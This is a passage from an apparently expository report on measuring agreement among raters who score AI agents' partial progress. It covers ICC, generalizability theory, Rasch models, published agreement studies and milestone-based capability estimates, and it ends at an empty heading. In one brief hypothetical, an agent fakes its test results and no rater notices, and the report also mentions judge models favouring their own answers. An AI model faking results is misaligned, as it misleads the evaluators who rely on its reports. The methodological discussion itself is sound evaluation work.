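With r = 0.645, the unrounded figure from the example, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average rating a reliability of 0.78 for two raters, 0.85 for three, 0.88 for four, 0.90 for five and 0.95 for ten. The second rater adds 0.14, but the fifth adds only 0.02, and doubling the panel from five to ten adds 0.05. The formula assumes that added raters are as good as the existing ones and make independent errors, so it overstates the gain when raters confer before scoring or tend to miss the same things.

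The average of many ratings can be reliable even when the individual ratings are not. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated people's warmth. The mean of all 30 had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's was below 0.30, and the researchers went on to draw conclusions about single observers. An evaluator would make the same mistake by measuring the reliability of a five-expert panel's mean rating and then applying that figure to a main study that uses one expert.

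An organiser can rearrange the formula to work out how many raters to hire. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval for this, rather than the estimate. To reach a consistency of 0.8 in the example, the organiser would need two raters based on the estimate of 0.73, but sixteen based on the lower end of 0.21. The organiser could close much of this gap by having the first two or three raters score more attempts.

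### Tasks and repeated runs

So far the calculation has treated each attempt as the thing to measure. Evaluators usually want to compare agents, though, and an agent's score can also mislead because the tasks happened to suit it or because one run went unusually well. Adding raters can't fix either problem, since they all rate the same runs on the same tasks.

Generalizability theory extends the ICC to several sources of error at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), nine years after a first article. An evaluator first runs a study to estimate the variance from each source, then uses the estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. If all agents attempt the same T tasks, with R runs of each, and the same J raters score everything, the error in comparing the agents' average scores is

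error = V_task / T + V_run / (T × R) + V_rater / J + V_rest / (T × R × J)

V_task is large when agents have different strengths, for example when one does well on databases and another on spreadsheets. V_run is the variation between runs of the same agent on the same task. V_rater is the variation from raters who consistently favour particular agents, and V_rest is the remaining disagreement about individual attempts. A rater's general severity has no term because it affects all agents equally.

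The table below assumes a variance between agents of 1.0, with V_task = 2.0, V_run = 1.5, V_rater = 0.05 and V_rest = 1.5. Only V_rest comes from the five-attempt example, and the other values are invented. Reliability is 1 / (1 + error).

| Tasks | Runs per task | Raters | Ratings per agent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 0.76 |
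| 20 | 1 | 3 | 60 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.82 |

Doubling the raters barely helps, because it does not reduce the two largest terms. Doubling the runs reduces one of them, and doubling the tasks reduces both. Thirty tasks with one rater do as well as twenty tasks with three, with half as many ratings, but there is no way to check agreement with only one rater.

Evidence from schools suggests that this pattern is realistic. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, gave 186 pupils three practical science tasks, such as measuring how much water paper towels absorb. Most of the measurement error came from the choice of tasks, since pupils who did well on one often did badly on another. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* discusses a problem with such studies, which is that pupils usually do each task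 only once, so a weakness at that task can't be told apart from a bad day. Evaluators face the same problem when they run an agent once on each task, but they can solve it more easily because an agent can repeat a task without remembering the first try.

An agent's result on a task can depend heavily on luck. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. On the hardest level, differences between runs of the same question accounted for about 70% of the variance in results for an agent based on the older model GPT-4o, and 37% for one based on GPT-5. They calculate that, with 400 runs in total, 100 tasks with four runs each would give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. That figure assumes that tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and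 it applies to a single agent's average score. The gain is smaller when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because the difficulty then affects both.

Adding tasks also has a limit, because V_rater / J doesn't depend on T. If V_rater were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the reliability of a single rater could never exceed 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, however many tasks the agents attempted. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this ceiling for language models that scored other systems' answers. On a set of chat questions called MT-Bench, it was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with the six current judges. In the applications covered by *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance, and repeated scoring mattered much less. Human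 experts may behave differently, so a small pilot with several tasks, runs and raters is the safest way to find out which of the three to spend more on.

### Removing rater severity

In the five-attempt example, rater 1 averages a point below the panel and rater 3 a point above it. Adding a point to all of rater 1's scores and taking one from all of rater 3's gives 2, 2, 2 for attempt A and 5, 5, 5 for C, so the raters differed on those two attempts only in severity. B's scores become 4, 3, 5 and D's become 7, 6, 8. E's become 7, 9, 5, so the raters do disagree about E.

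This simple correction breaks down near the ends of the scale, where a severe rater can't go below 0, and when raters have scored different attempts. The many-facet Rasch model deals with both. It builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and Michael Linacre published the version for several raters in 1989. In the notation of Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, it is

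log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k and P_(k−1) are the probabilities that a rater gives a score of k and k − 1. For a progress rating, θ is how far the attempt got, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. The difficulty of the question on the rating form is δ, which can be dropped if the panel gives one holistic score. Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, then reports each attempt's θ with severity removed.

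Severity is measured in logits. If an average rater is equally likely to give an attempt a 6 or a 7, then between those two scores a rater who is one logit more severe will choose the 7 only 27% of the time. Differences between real raters can be much larger. In *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection*, 55 people rated six candidates for a senior post among trainee doctors, and their severity ranged from −2.17 to 2.26 logits. Five raters gave every candidate the top mark on every question, so their ratings didn't help the hospital tell who was best. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models in language teaching, differences in severity accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings of the test's items, compared with 11% in the five-attempt example.

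The model needs raters to overlap in the attempts they score. If rater 1 reads only one agent's attempts and rater 3 reads only another's, no calculation can show whether low scores come from a harsh rater or a weak agent. The same problem arises when panels from different years rate different agents. The usual solution is to have all raters score some of the same attempts.

Subtracting a rater's general severity also assumes that this severity stays constant, which *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* considers unlikely in practice. Raters get tired, or grow stricter after reading several good attempts. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets severity change over time, but needs enough ratings to estimate the change. Subtracting general severity does not correct for a rater who is harsh towards only one agent. An analyst has to check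 for that separately by seeing whether the rater's scores for that agent are lower than the model predicts.

### What the coefficients cannot show

None of these coefficients can detect a mistake that all the raters share. If the agent in attempt D had faked its test results and nobody on the panel had noticed, the ICC would still be 0.65. Perfect agreement also shouldn't be the aim, because raters who differ in severity ought to give different scores, as *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues.

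Raters can also agree closely on a badly designed scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate online comments on several five-point scales. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but the thresholds between neighbouring points were out of order. When that happens, some middle points are not the most likely answer for any comment, so the scale has fewer useful points than it seems to. A panel that uses a 0 to 10 scale should check that its raters use the 4s and the 6s.

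The ICC also depends on which attempts are in the set. If attempt A, a bad one, is removed from the example, the variance between attempts falls from 4.0 to 1.6 and the ICC for one rater drops from 0.65 to 0.39, even though no rater has changed a score. By a common rule of thumb, which Mustahsan and colleagues repeat, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, one from 0.5 up to 0.75 is moderate, and one of at least 0.75 is good, so the removal moves this panel from moderate to poor.

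An evaluator can easily raise the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) by adding a few hopeless attempts or by mixing easy tasks with hard ones. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling tasks with different average scores can make the ICC higher than it is for any single task. Comparing ICCs between studies is therefore risky. A panel ranking similar agents will get a lower ICC than one sorting experts from beginners, even if the first panel's raters are more careful.

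For that reason a report should also give the error in points on the scale, which doesn't depend directly on how much the attempts differ. In the full example, the typical error is √2.2, or about 1.5 points, for one rater's score and 0.9 points for the mean of three. When the same three raters score two attempts, severity cancels out, and the attempts' means have to differ by about 1.96 × √(2 × 1.5 / 3) = 2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. D and C are two points apart, so even that gap is borderline. Published claims often rest on smaller gaps. Anand collected 60 reported improvements on tests that language models had scored, and the median was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The smallest difference those tests could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the test.

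## Studies that measured how well human raters agree

Researchers have measured agreement between people who judged freelance projects, office work, answers to business cases, coaching conversations and research papers. The figures range from an ICC of 0.25 to 94% agreement. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions the raters answered and the mix of good and bad work they judged, so each figure needs to be interpreted with both in mind before it is applied to a panel.

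### Would a client accept the work?

The highest agreement figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test that AI agents almost always failed. Agents were given 240 projects, most of them real jobs from freelance platforms, such as product designs, architectural plans and small games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The evaluators, a mix of trained workers and subject experts, read the client's brief and compared the agent's work with the freelancer's, knowing which was which. They scored the agent's work 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it met the brief as well as the freelancer's work did, and 3 if it was also better overall. The final score was the majority verdict of up to three separate evaluations.

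The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Most verdicts took little judgment, because 17.6% of the agents' deliverables contained corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and they spent 11.4 minutes on average.

The best agent in the paper succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, and two people who each passed 3% of the deliverables at random would agree on about 94% of them. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement is therefore not evidence that they would pick out the same few successes. The team's other checks are more informative. They audited every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of the authors re-examined 50 random projects and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. This puts the rate of wrong failures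 below about 5.8% with 95% confidence, although the authors were checking their own project.

The evaluators had also practised before they reached 94.4% agreement, which they did using the final version of the instructions. The team had revised the instructions and audited the evaluators' work until they agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work improves and its flaws become harder to spot. More experienced evaluators with more time might offset some of that fall.

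The team first tried detailed rubrics but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. This supports holistic rating for work of this kind, but the team doesn't report how well raters agreed when using the rubrics, so we can't tell which method is more reliable.

### Which of two attempts is better?

Because almost every agent failed almost every project, Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project. The evaluators judged which deliverable was closer to something a reasonable client would accept, or rated the two equally close. If both agents had succeeded, which must have been rare, the evaluators compared overall quality instead. This comes close to a panel rating of progress, because several people separately judged how near the agents' unfinished work was to being done.

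Evaluators chose between the first agent, the second agent and a tie, and two evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random answers. Kappa is about 0.35 if they used the three answers equally often, and lower if they favoured one. They picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, compared with about 22% for random answers. In most disagreements, one evaluator picked a winner and the other called a tie. Evaluators could usually tell which attempt had got further, but they often disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to matter. This is a bigger problem for a 0 to 10 scale than for a ranking, because raters using a scale have to judge the size of every difference.

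In *GDPval*, a study of office work by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), experts made a similar choice, but between a model's work and a professional's. The tasks came from 44 occupations and included preparing a presentation or a financial forecast. The professionals who wrote them had 14 years of experience on average. Other specialists in the same occupations graded the results of 220 tasks, usually with three graders for each deliverable. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

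To blind the graders, the team removed models' names from the file names but left the content unchanged, so graders could still have guessed where some of the work came from. Claude's deliverables were often written in the first person, and Grok's sometimes included its name.

A grader's score H is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

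agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two graders score 0 if they choose opposite sides and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. On this measure, experts had 70.8% agreement with one another and 65.7% agreement with an automated grader based on GPT-5.

If graders answered at random, with the same overall preferences as each other, the formula for these percentages would still give at least 50%. Agreement between experts is therefore at most about 0.42 after a correction for chance like the one in kappa. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and the ordinal version of alpha take the order into account. Reporting one of them would have made the result much easier to compare with other studies.

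The gap between the automated grader and a second expert is also larger than the raw agreement rates suggest. The second expert's agreement rate is 20.8 points above the 50% baseline, while the automated grader's is 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much. The automated grader did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to other evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

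Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to win. Some of the agreement is due to chance, since graders are more likely to agree by chance when nearly all verdicts go the same way. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so its verdicts were more evenly split. Raw agreement can therefore fall as models catch up with professionals, even if graders are as careful as before.

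### What score does an attempt deserve?

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, built a test of 615 questions from 238 business-school teaching cases. A model reads a case about a company and answers a question about it, for example by valuing a carmaker or advising a hospital on a promotion. Each response is a single written answer rather than an agent's attempt at a task, but experts can give it partial credit, from 0% to 100%.

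To check the automated scores, three annotators with experience of grading in business schools each graded the same ten answers. They read the case and the instructor's solution, then wrote their own rubrics before seeing the model's answer. They marked each criterion as met or not met before seeing the automated rubric and score, so the automated score could not influence theirs.

Only 14 of the 30 pairs of human scores (46.7%) were within ten percentage points of each other. Scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, so one criterion was worth roughly nine points, and annotators who differed by two criteria would usually have differed by more than ten points. The annotators' rubrics also differed in length, by 3.6 criteria on average.

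All three annotators had the instructor's solution but still disagreed, because each had to decide which parts of it mattered and how strictly to mark them. The study can't separate the effects of these two decisions, since the annotators never applied a shared rubric before seeing the automated one. An organiser who wants to know whether a panel disagrees because of the scale or the raters would need to test the panel with and without a shared rubric.

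The automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human ones, and 40% of them were within ten points of a human score. That is close to the 46.7% for pairs of humans, but the humans often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard. The sample is also only ten answers. If these are treated as independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9.

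The annotators were much more positive about the automated scores once they had seen them. They called 96% of the scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of the comparisons they preferred the automated score or considered it equivalent to their own. Patel and colleagues take this as support for using the scores to compare models. It could also mean that graders will accept a wide range of scores if each comes with a plausible explanation. That would be a reason to collect panel ratings before anyone sees another score.

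Robotics researchers have collected far more progress scores, but their study design can't measure how well raters agree. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities tested seven control programs for a robot arm. An evaluator arranged some objects, chose a task and ran two of the programs one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator scored each run from 0 to 100 for the furthest progress it had made, said which run was better and explained why. After each of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator also scored the other five programs on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

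Evaluators regularly gave two runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one of them, for example because the robot had moved faster or more confidently. The progress scores may still be correct, because two robots can get equally far in different ways. Speed may also indicate how reliably a program would do the task again. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. The finding also suggests asking a panel about quality separately, so that raters who admire an attempt don't raise its progress score.

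To test ways of ranking the programs, Atreya and colleagues compared each ranking with a reference ranking based on all 4,284 runs. Rankings from the paired comparisons came much closer to the reference than rankings from the usual approach of testing every program on a small fixed set of tasks. But the reference ranking was itself based on averages of the evaluators' progress scores. The test can therefore show that a smaller sample gives nearly the same ranking as a larger one, but not that the scores measure progress correctly, because an error common to most evaluators would affect both rankings. Using this reference ranking also puts preferences at a disadvantage, since any preference based on speed or confidence counts as noise.

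Only one evaluator scored each comparison, so we don't know how closely a second evaluator's scores would have matched. The project stores recordings of the runs, so a second group of evaluators could score a sample of them without operating a robot.

Conversations give raters even fewer concrete things to judge. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people hold 155 conversations with five AI coaching agents about health goals such as sleeping better. After each conversation, the user answered 19 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Three professional health coaches later read all 155 transcripts and answered the same questions, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model. The table shows the ICCs between the coaches' average ratings, the users' ratings and the model's ratings.

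| Subject of the questions | Coaches and users | Coaches and model | Users and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How usable the agent was | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| The working relationship between coach and client | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons to change | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.26 |
| Whether goals were specific, measurable and realistic | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

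Raters agreed least overall on the questions about motivational interviewing. The ICC between the coaches and the model was −0.09, which means that their ratings of the same conversation were no more alike than their ratings of different ones. Users know directly whether an agent helped them feel more confident, but someone reading the transcript has to guess. Agreement with the language model was highest on goal setting, where Srinivas and colleagues say the questions are more objective. They describe agreement on goal setting as the highest overall, but coaches and users agreed slightly more about usability.

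These figures compare coaches with users, and averaging the three coaches' ratings hides how much they differed. A single coach would probably have agreed less with the users than the average did. Each user rated only their own five conversations, so differences in how harshly users rate also lower the ICC. The comparison is still relevant to long tasks, because an expert who reads a transcript may misjudge how useful the result is to the person who has to use it.

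### Two committees for the same research paper

The best-known tests of expert agreement on open-ended work come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submitted papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 62% of papers, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.3.

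The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the test with about 10% of a much larger set of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have changed about half the list of accepted papers, as in the earlier test.

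Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalysed its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They concluded that about half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. On that estimate, a single reviewer has a reliability of about 0.5, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.75 for the mean of three. They also found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but they concluded that the review process had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

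The accept-or-reject decision makes the disagreement look worse, because two committees can give a paper nearly the same score and still reach opposite decisions. A panel that publishes graded scores avoids this problem, but half of each reviewer's score would still be subjective. The submissions were also finished papers by human researchers. Reviewers of an agent's half-finished research project would have less to read and would have to guess more, so their agreement could well be lower.

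### Why the figures can't be ranked

The last column of the table gives the agreement that careless or random judgments could produce, where it is possible to work that out.

| Study and question | Who judged each item | What the raters knew | Agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues: would a client accept the agent's work? | Up to three evaluators | Which work was the freelancer's | 94.4% | About 94% if each passed 3% |
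| Mazeika and colleagues: which agent's work is closer to acceptable? | Up to three evaluators | What the freelancer had produced | 56.9% | 33% if all answers are equally common |
| Patwardhan and colleagues: is the model's or the professional's work better? | Usually three specialists | No labels on the work | 70.8%, with half credit when one grader sees a tie | At least 50% |
| Patel and colleagues: what share of the criteria does the answer meet? | Three business-school graders | The instructor's solution, but no automated score | 46.7% of pairs within 10 points | Depends on the spread of scores |
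| Atreya and colleagues: how far did the robot get? | One evaluator | Not which program was running | Not measurable with one evaluator | None |
| Srinivas and colleagues: how well did the agent coach? | One user and three coaches | Users took part, coaches read transcripts | ICC of 0.25 to 0.52 between users and coaches | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2014: should the conference accept the paper? | Two committees | Not the authors' names | 74% | About 62% |

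The raw percentages in the two results from Mazeika and colleagues are misleading. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time when accepting or rejecting work and 56.9% of the time when comparing two agents. But if each evaluator passed 4% of the deliverables, kappa for the accept-or-reject verdicts would be only 0.27, lower than the 0.35 estimated for the comparisons. The evaluators may have been just as good at comparing agents, even though that task looks harder.

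### What makes raters agree

In every study with many obvious failures, those failures raise the raw percentage agreement, partly because raters recognise bad work easily and partly through chance. For a panel that rates partial attempts, the more useful figure is agreement on the attempts that at least one rater thought had made real progress, because a single rater can recognise an obvious failure such as an empty file.

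A reference solution probably helps raters agree, but less than one might hope. The freelance evaluators had one for both of their tasks, and the business-school graders had one when they scored the same answer at 0% and 100%. Raters can see from a reference what finished work looks like, but not how much credit partial work deserves. None of these studies had the same raters judge the same work with and without a reference, so the size of its effect is unknown.

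Raters seem to agree more when the questions are narrow. In the coaching study, agreement across the three kinds of rater was steadier for specific, measurable goals than for motivation. The business-school graders, who had the most freedom to define their criteria, disagreed widely. The evidence is thin because the studies also differ in their material and raters, but it favours giving a panel one written definition of progress.

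Raters are likely to agree least about competent work with subtle faults, and better agents produce more of it. A panel that agreed well about the failures of earlier agents may agree less when newer agents nearly succeed, so an evaluator should measure reliability again for each generation of agents.

None of the agreement figures above comes from several experts separately grading the same unfinished attempts by AI agents on a scale of progress. The closest are from the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators judged only which of two attempts got further. A pilot study could fill this gap with a moderate amount of expert time. Five experts could each rate 50 unfinished attempts, for a total of 250 ratings. This would take about 70 hours if each rating took 17 minutes, the time evaluators spent comparing two agents' freelance work. It would take over 250 hours if each rating took the hour or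 more that specialists needed for office work.

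## Expert ratings compared with tests and milestone checks

A program could score the 50 attempts in such a pilot within minutes. Paying experts is worthwhile only if their ratings differ from the results of tests and milestone checks, and if the experts are usually right when they differ. Few studies have scored the same attempts both ways, and the most direct comparison comes from software development.

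### Code that passes its tests but needs repair

In its August 2025 study, METR gave an agent 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' own developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each task, 1.3 hours on average. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The developer who first did each task had written tests for it, which the agent couldn't see. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The 26 tests for that task run the function on ten kinds of input and check the output. They don't check whether the agent documented the function or wrote tests of its own, although a project of this size needs both.

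The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, one per task, to see whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was good enough, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Kind of defect | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
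| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of defect. All 11 attempts that failed the tests had a fault in the core function, so in this sample the tests never rejected working code. The other defects were about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed, so passing the tests was weak evidence that the agent had done the rest of the task.

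METR also estimated how long a person would need to bring each attempt up to standard. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four attempts that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Repair time measures progress in the same way as the illustrative 0 to 10 scale given earlier. If the job takes 78 minutes from scratch, the attempts that passed would score about 6.7 and those that failed about 3.9, whereas a pass/fail rule would give them 10 and 0. The attempts that passed needed only slightly more than half the repair time of those that failed, so passing did indicate progress, but the two groups were much closer than pass/fail scores suggest.

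These repair times are rough. METR's reviewers estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human developer's version, and the original developers took no part. This method may overestimate the repair time for code that is sound but organised differently. The estimates also assume that a person does the repairs, but the agent might have added the missing documentation in a few minutes if told that it had forgotten it.

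The sample is also small. Zero usable attempts out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The four attempts that passed the tests are even weaker evidence, because if half of all test-passing attempts were usable, all four would still be unusable about 6% of the time. METR (2026) later found a usable rate of roughly half when project maintainers reviewed test-passing solutions from SWE-bench Verified.

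Both projects have strict standards, and others might have accepted more of the code. METR also picked tasks that came with many good tests, and it used fairly basic software to run the model. Agents have improved a lot since early 2025, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to current agents.

### Multiplying milestone pass rates

Milestone checks give partial credit without a reviewer. An influential version comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), in which Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to estimate an agent's chance of completing a dangerous task even when it almost never succeeded. Running the agent many times is a poor way to estimate this, because an agent with a 1% chance of success has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of failing 20 runs in a row, and the evaluator then can't distinguish it from an agent with no chance.

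Their method divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, counts how often it passes that one, and multiplies the results:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ after M₁) × P(M₃ after M₂) × P(M₄ after M₃)

If the pass rates on four successive milestones are 50%, 40%, 50% and 10%, the chance of completing the task is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. An estimate based on 20 runs at each milestone would be zero only about 12% of the time, almost always because the agent failed the last milestone on all 20 runs. If the four stages are about equally long, these runs take about as much computing as 20 complete runs.

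The product estimates how often the agent will finish, not how far it usually gets. In complete runs, the same agent would pass the first milestone 50% of the time, the first two 20%, the first three 10% and all four 1%. With equal weights, its average progress score would be 0.20. If a new version passed the last milestone in 50% of the runs that reached it, instead of 10%, its chance of finishing would rise from 1% to 5%. Its average progress score would rise only from 0.20 to 0.21, because so few runs reach the last milestone. An average progress score can therefore barely change even when an agent gets much better at the end of a task.

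Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, mainly from GAIA. They compared 100 complete runs of each task with 100 runs at each milestone. At first they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. Under this rule, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

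The method underestimated agents because they can reach the right answer by routes other than the set milestones. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another, which should have favoured the method, so the problem is likely to be worse on more open tasks. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can sensibly start with any of several faults, but a fixed order of milestones allows for only one starting point. On dangerous tasks, underestimating an agent is more harmful than overestimating it, because it makes the agent look safer than it is.

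### Experts who choose the agent's next step

When an agent couldn't get past a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues brought in an expert. At each step, the software gets several possible next steps from the model and lists them in order of how likely the model was to produce them. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down it is, the more the expert has helped. Picking the option at position i counts as

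help = log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits

The first option counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. If a task has three steps and the expert picks the first option twice and then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4%.

The method is flawed because it lowers an agent's estimated success rate for help the agent didn't need. Even if every option would have worked, picking the first one halves the estimate. An agent that makes no mistakes on a ten-step task would get an estimate of 1/1,024, or 0.1%. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates.

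This criticism applies to the formula and doesn't show that the experts judged the steps badly. The method works on tasks that nobody can divide into milestones, and it can bring out abilities that an agent rarely shows by itself. But it takes far more expert time than rating a finished attempt. An attempt of 300 steps with ten options each would give the expert up to 3,000 options to read. The result measures how much help the agent needed to finish, so it can't replace a rating of how far the agent got alone.

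### What the agent keeps after a failure

Multiplied pass rates apply to one uninterrupted run, but an agent in use may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied what a record of only failures implies about an agent that gets many tries. The answer depends on whether a failure erases the agent's earlier progress.

Phuong and colleagues published results for a task with four milestones, where two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten of their runs at every milestone. Each model's 40 failures don't prove that its chance of success is zero. A model with an 8.8% chance of success in each run would still fail all 40 runs 2.5% of the time, so an evaluator who wants 97.5% confidence can't rule that rate out.

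If an agent has an 8.8% chance of passing a milestone on each try and must start again after every failure, it needs four successes in a row to finish. Its chance of doing this within 100 tries, counting each attempt at a single milestone as one try, is about 0.5%. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 98%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries an agent could have before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. If every failure erases the agent's progress, a formula gives 169 tries, and a computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10.

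The calculation relies on assumptions that the forty runs can't test. Agents must do no better in real use than they did from the prepared starting points, and they must have no way to complete the task without passing the milestones. The results must also not share a hidden cause. Suppose two milestones both require a website that is online in 10% of runs. An agent that passes whenever the site is up has a 10% chance of passing both in a row, but multiplying the two rates gives 1%.

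The paper gives raters a reason to check what an agent has saved. Two agents might each log in to a system and fill in half of a form, but one saves a draft and the other loses everything when the session expires. A milestone for filling in half of the form gives both the same credit. An expert who looks at the final state can see that anyone continuing the second agent's work would have to start again.

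### Milestones and human ratings in Minecraft

None of these studies had people rate attempts on a graded scale as well as checking milestones. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. It has 813 tasks with up to four parts that depend on one another, and the agent has to work out some parts that the instructions don't state. After each step, a program checks milestones such as whether the agent is carrying a certain item. On the tasks with four parts, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 53% of the milestones but finished only 12% of the tasks.

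Annotators watched recordings of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts and rated each one from 1 to 5. Ratings rose with the number of milestones the program found completed, from an average below 3 when it found none to close to 4 when it found all of them. Ju and colleagues conclude that the milestones are a reliable proxy for human judgment.

The ratings show that the two measures are related, but averages near 4 for completed attempts and below 3 for failed ones are not close agreement. If annotators and milestones had measured the same thing, the averages should have been near 5 and near 1. The averages also don't show how much the groups overlap. In a hypothetical example, half of the completed attempts are rated 5 and half 3, while half of the failed attempts are rated 4 and half 1. The averages are 4 and 2.5, much like the published ones, but in a random pair of one completed and one failed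 attempt, the failed one would have the higher rating a quarter of the time.

Part of the gap probably arises because annotators were asked to rate how well the agent had carried out the task. They might take a point off an agent that wandered about before finishing, or give an extra point to one that made a sensible attempt but failed. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to mine coal and trade it for a helmet. It started on the coal within about two seconds but never collected any, then left the area and got lost. A rater could reasonably give that attempt more than the lowest score.

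The ratings were not independent of the milestones either. Before rating an attempt as a whole, annotators judged each milestone themselves and compared their judgment with the program's result, which may have pulled their ratings towards that result. The team had also dropped 226 of its original 1,039 tasks after annotators rejected them. A faulty milestone rule was one of the grounds for rejection, so people had already approved the remaining milestones. A stronger test would use raters who haven't seen the milestones and compare their ratings with the milestone scores for each attempt.

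### Checkpoint scores and finished tasks

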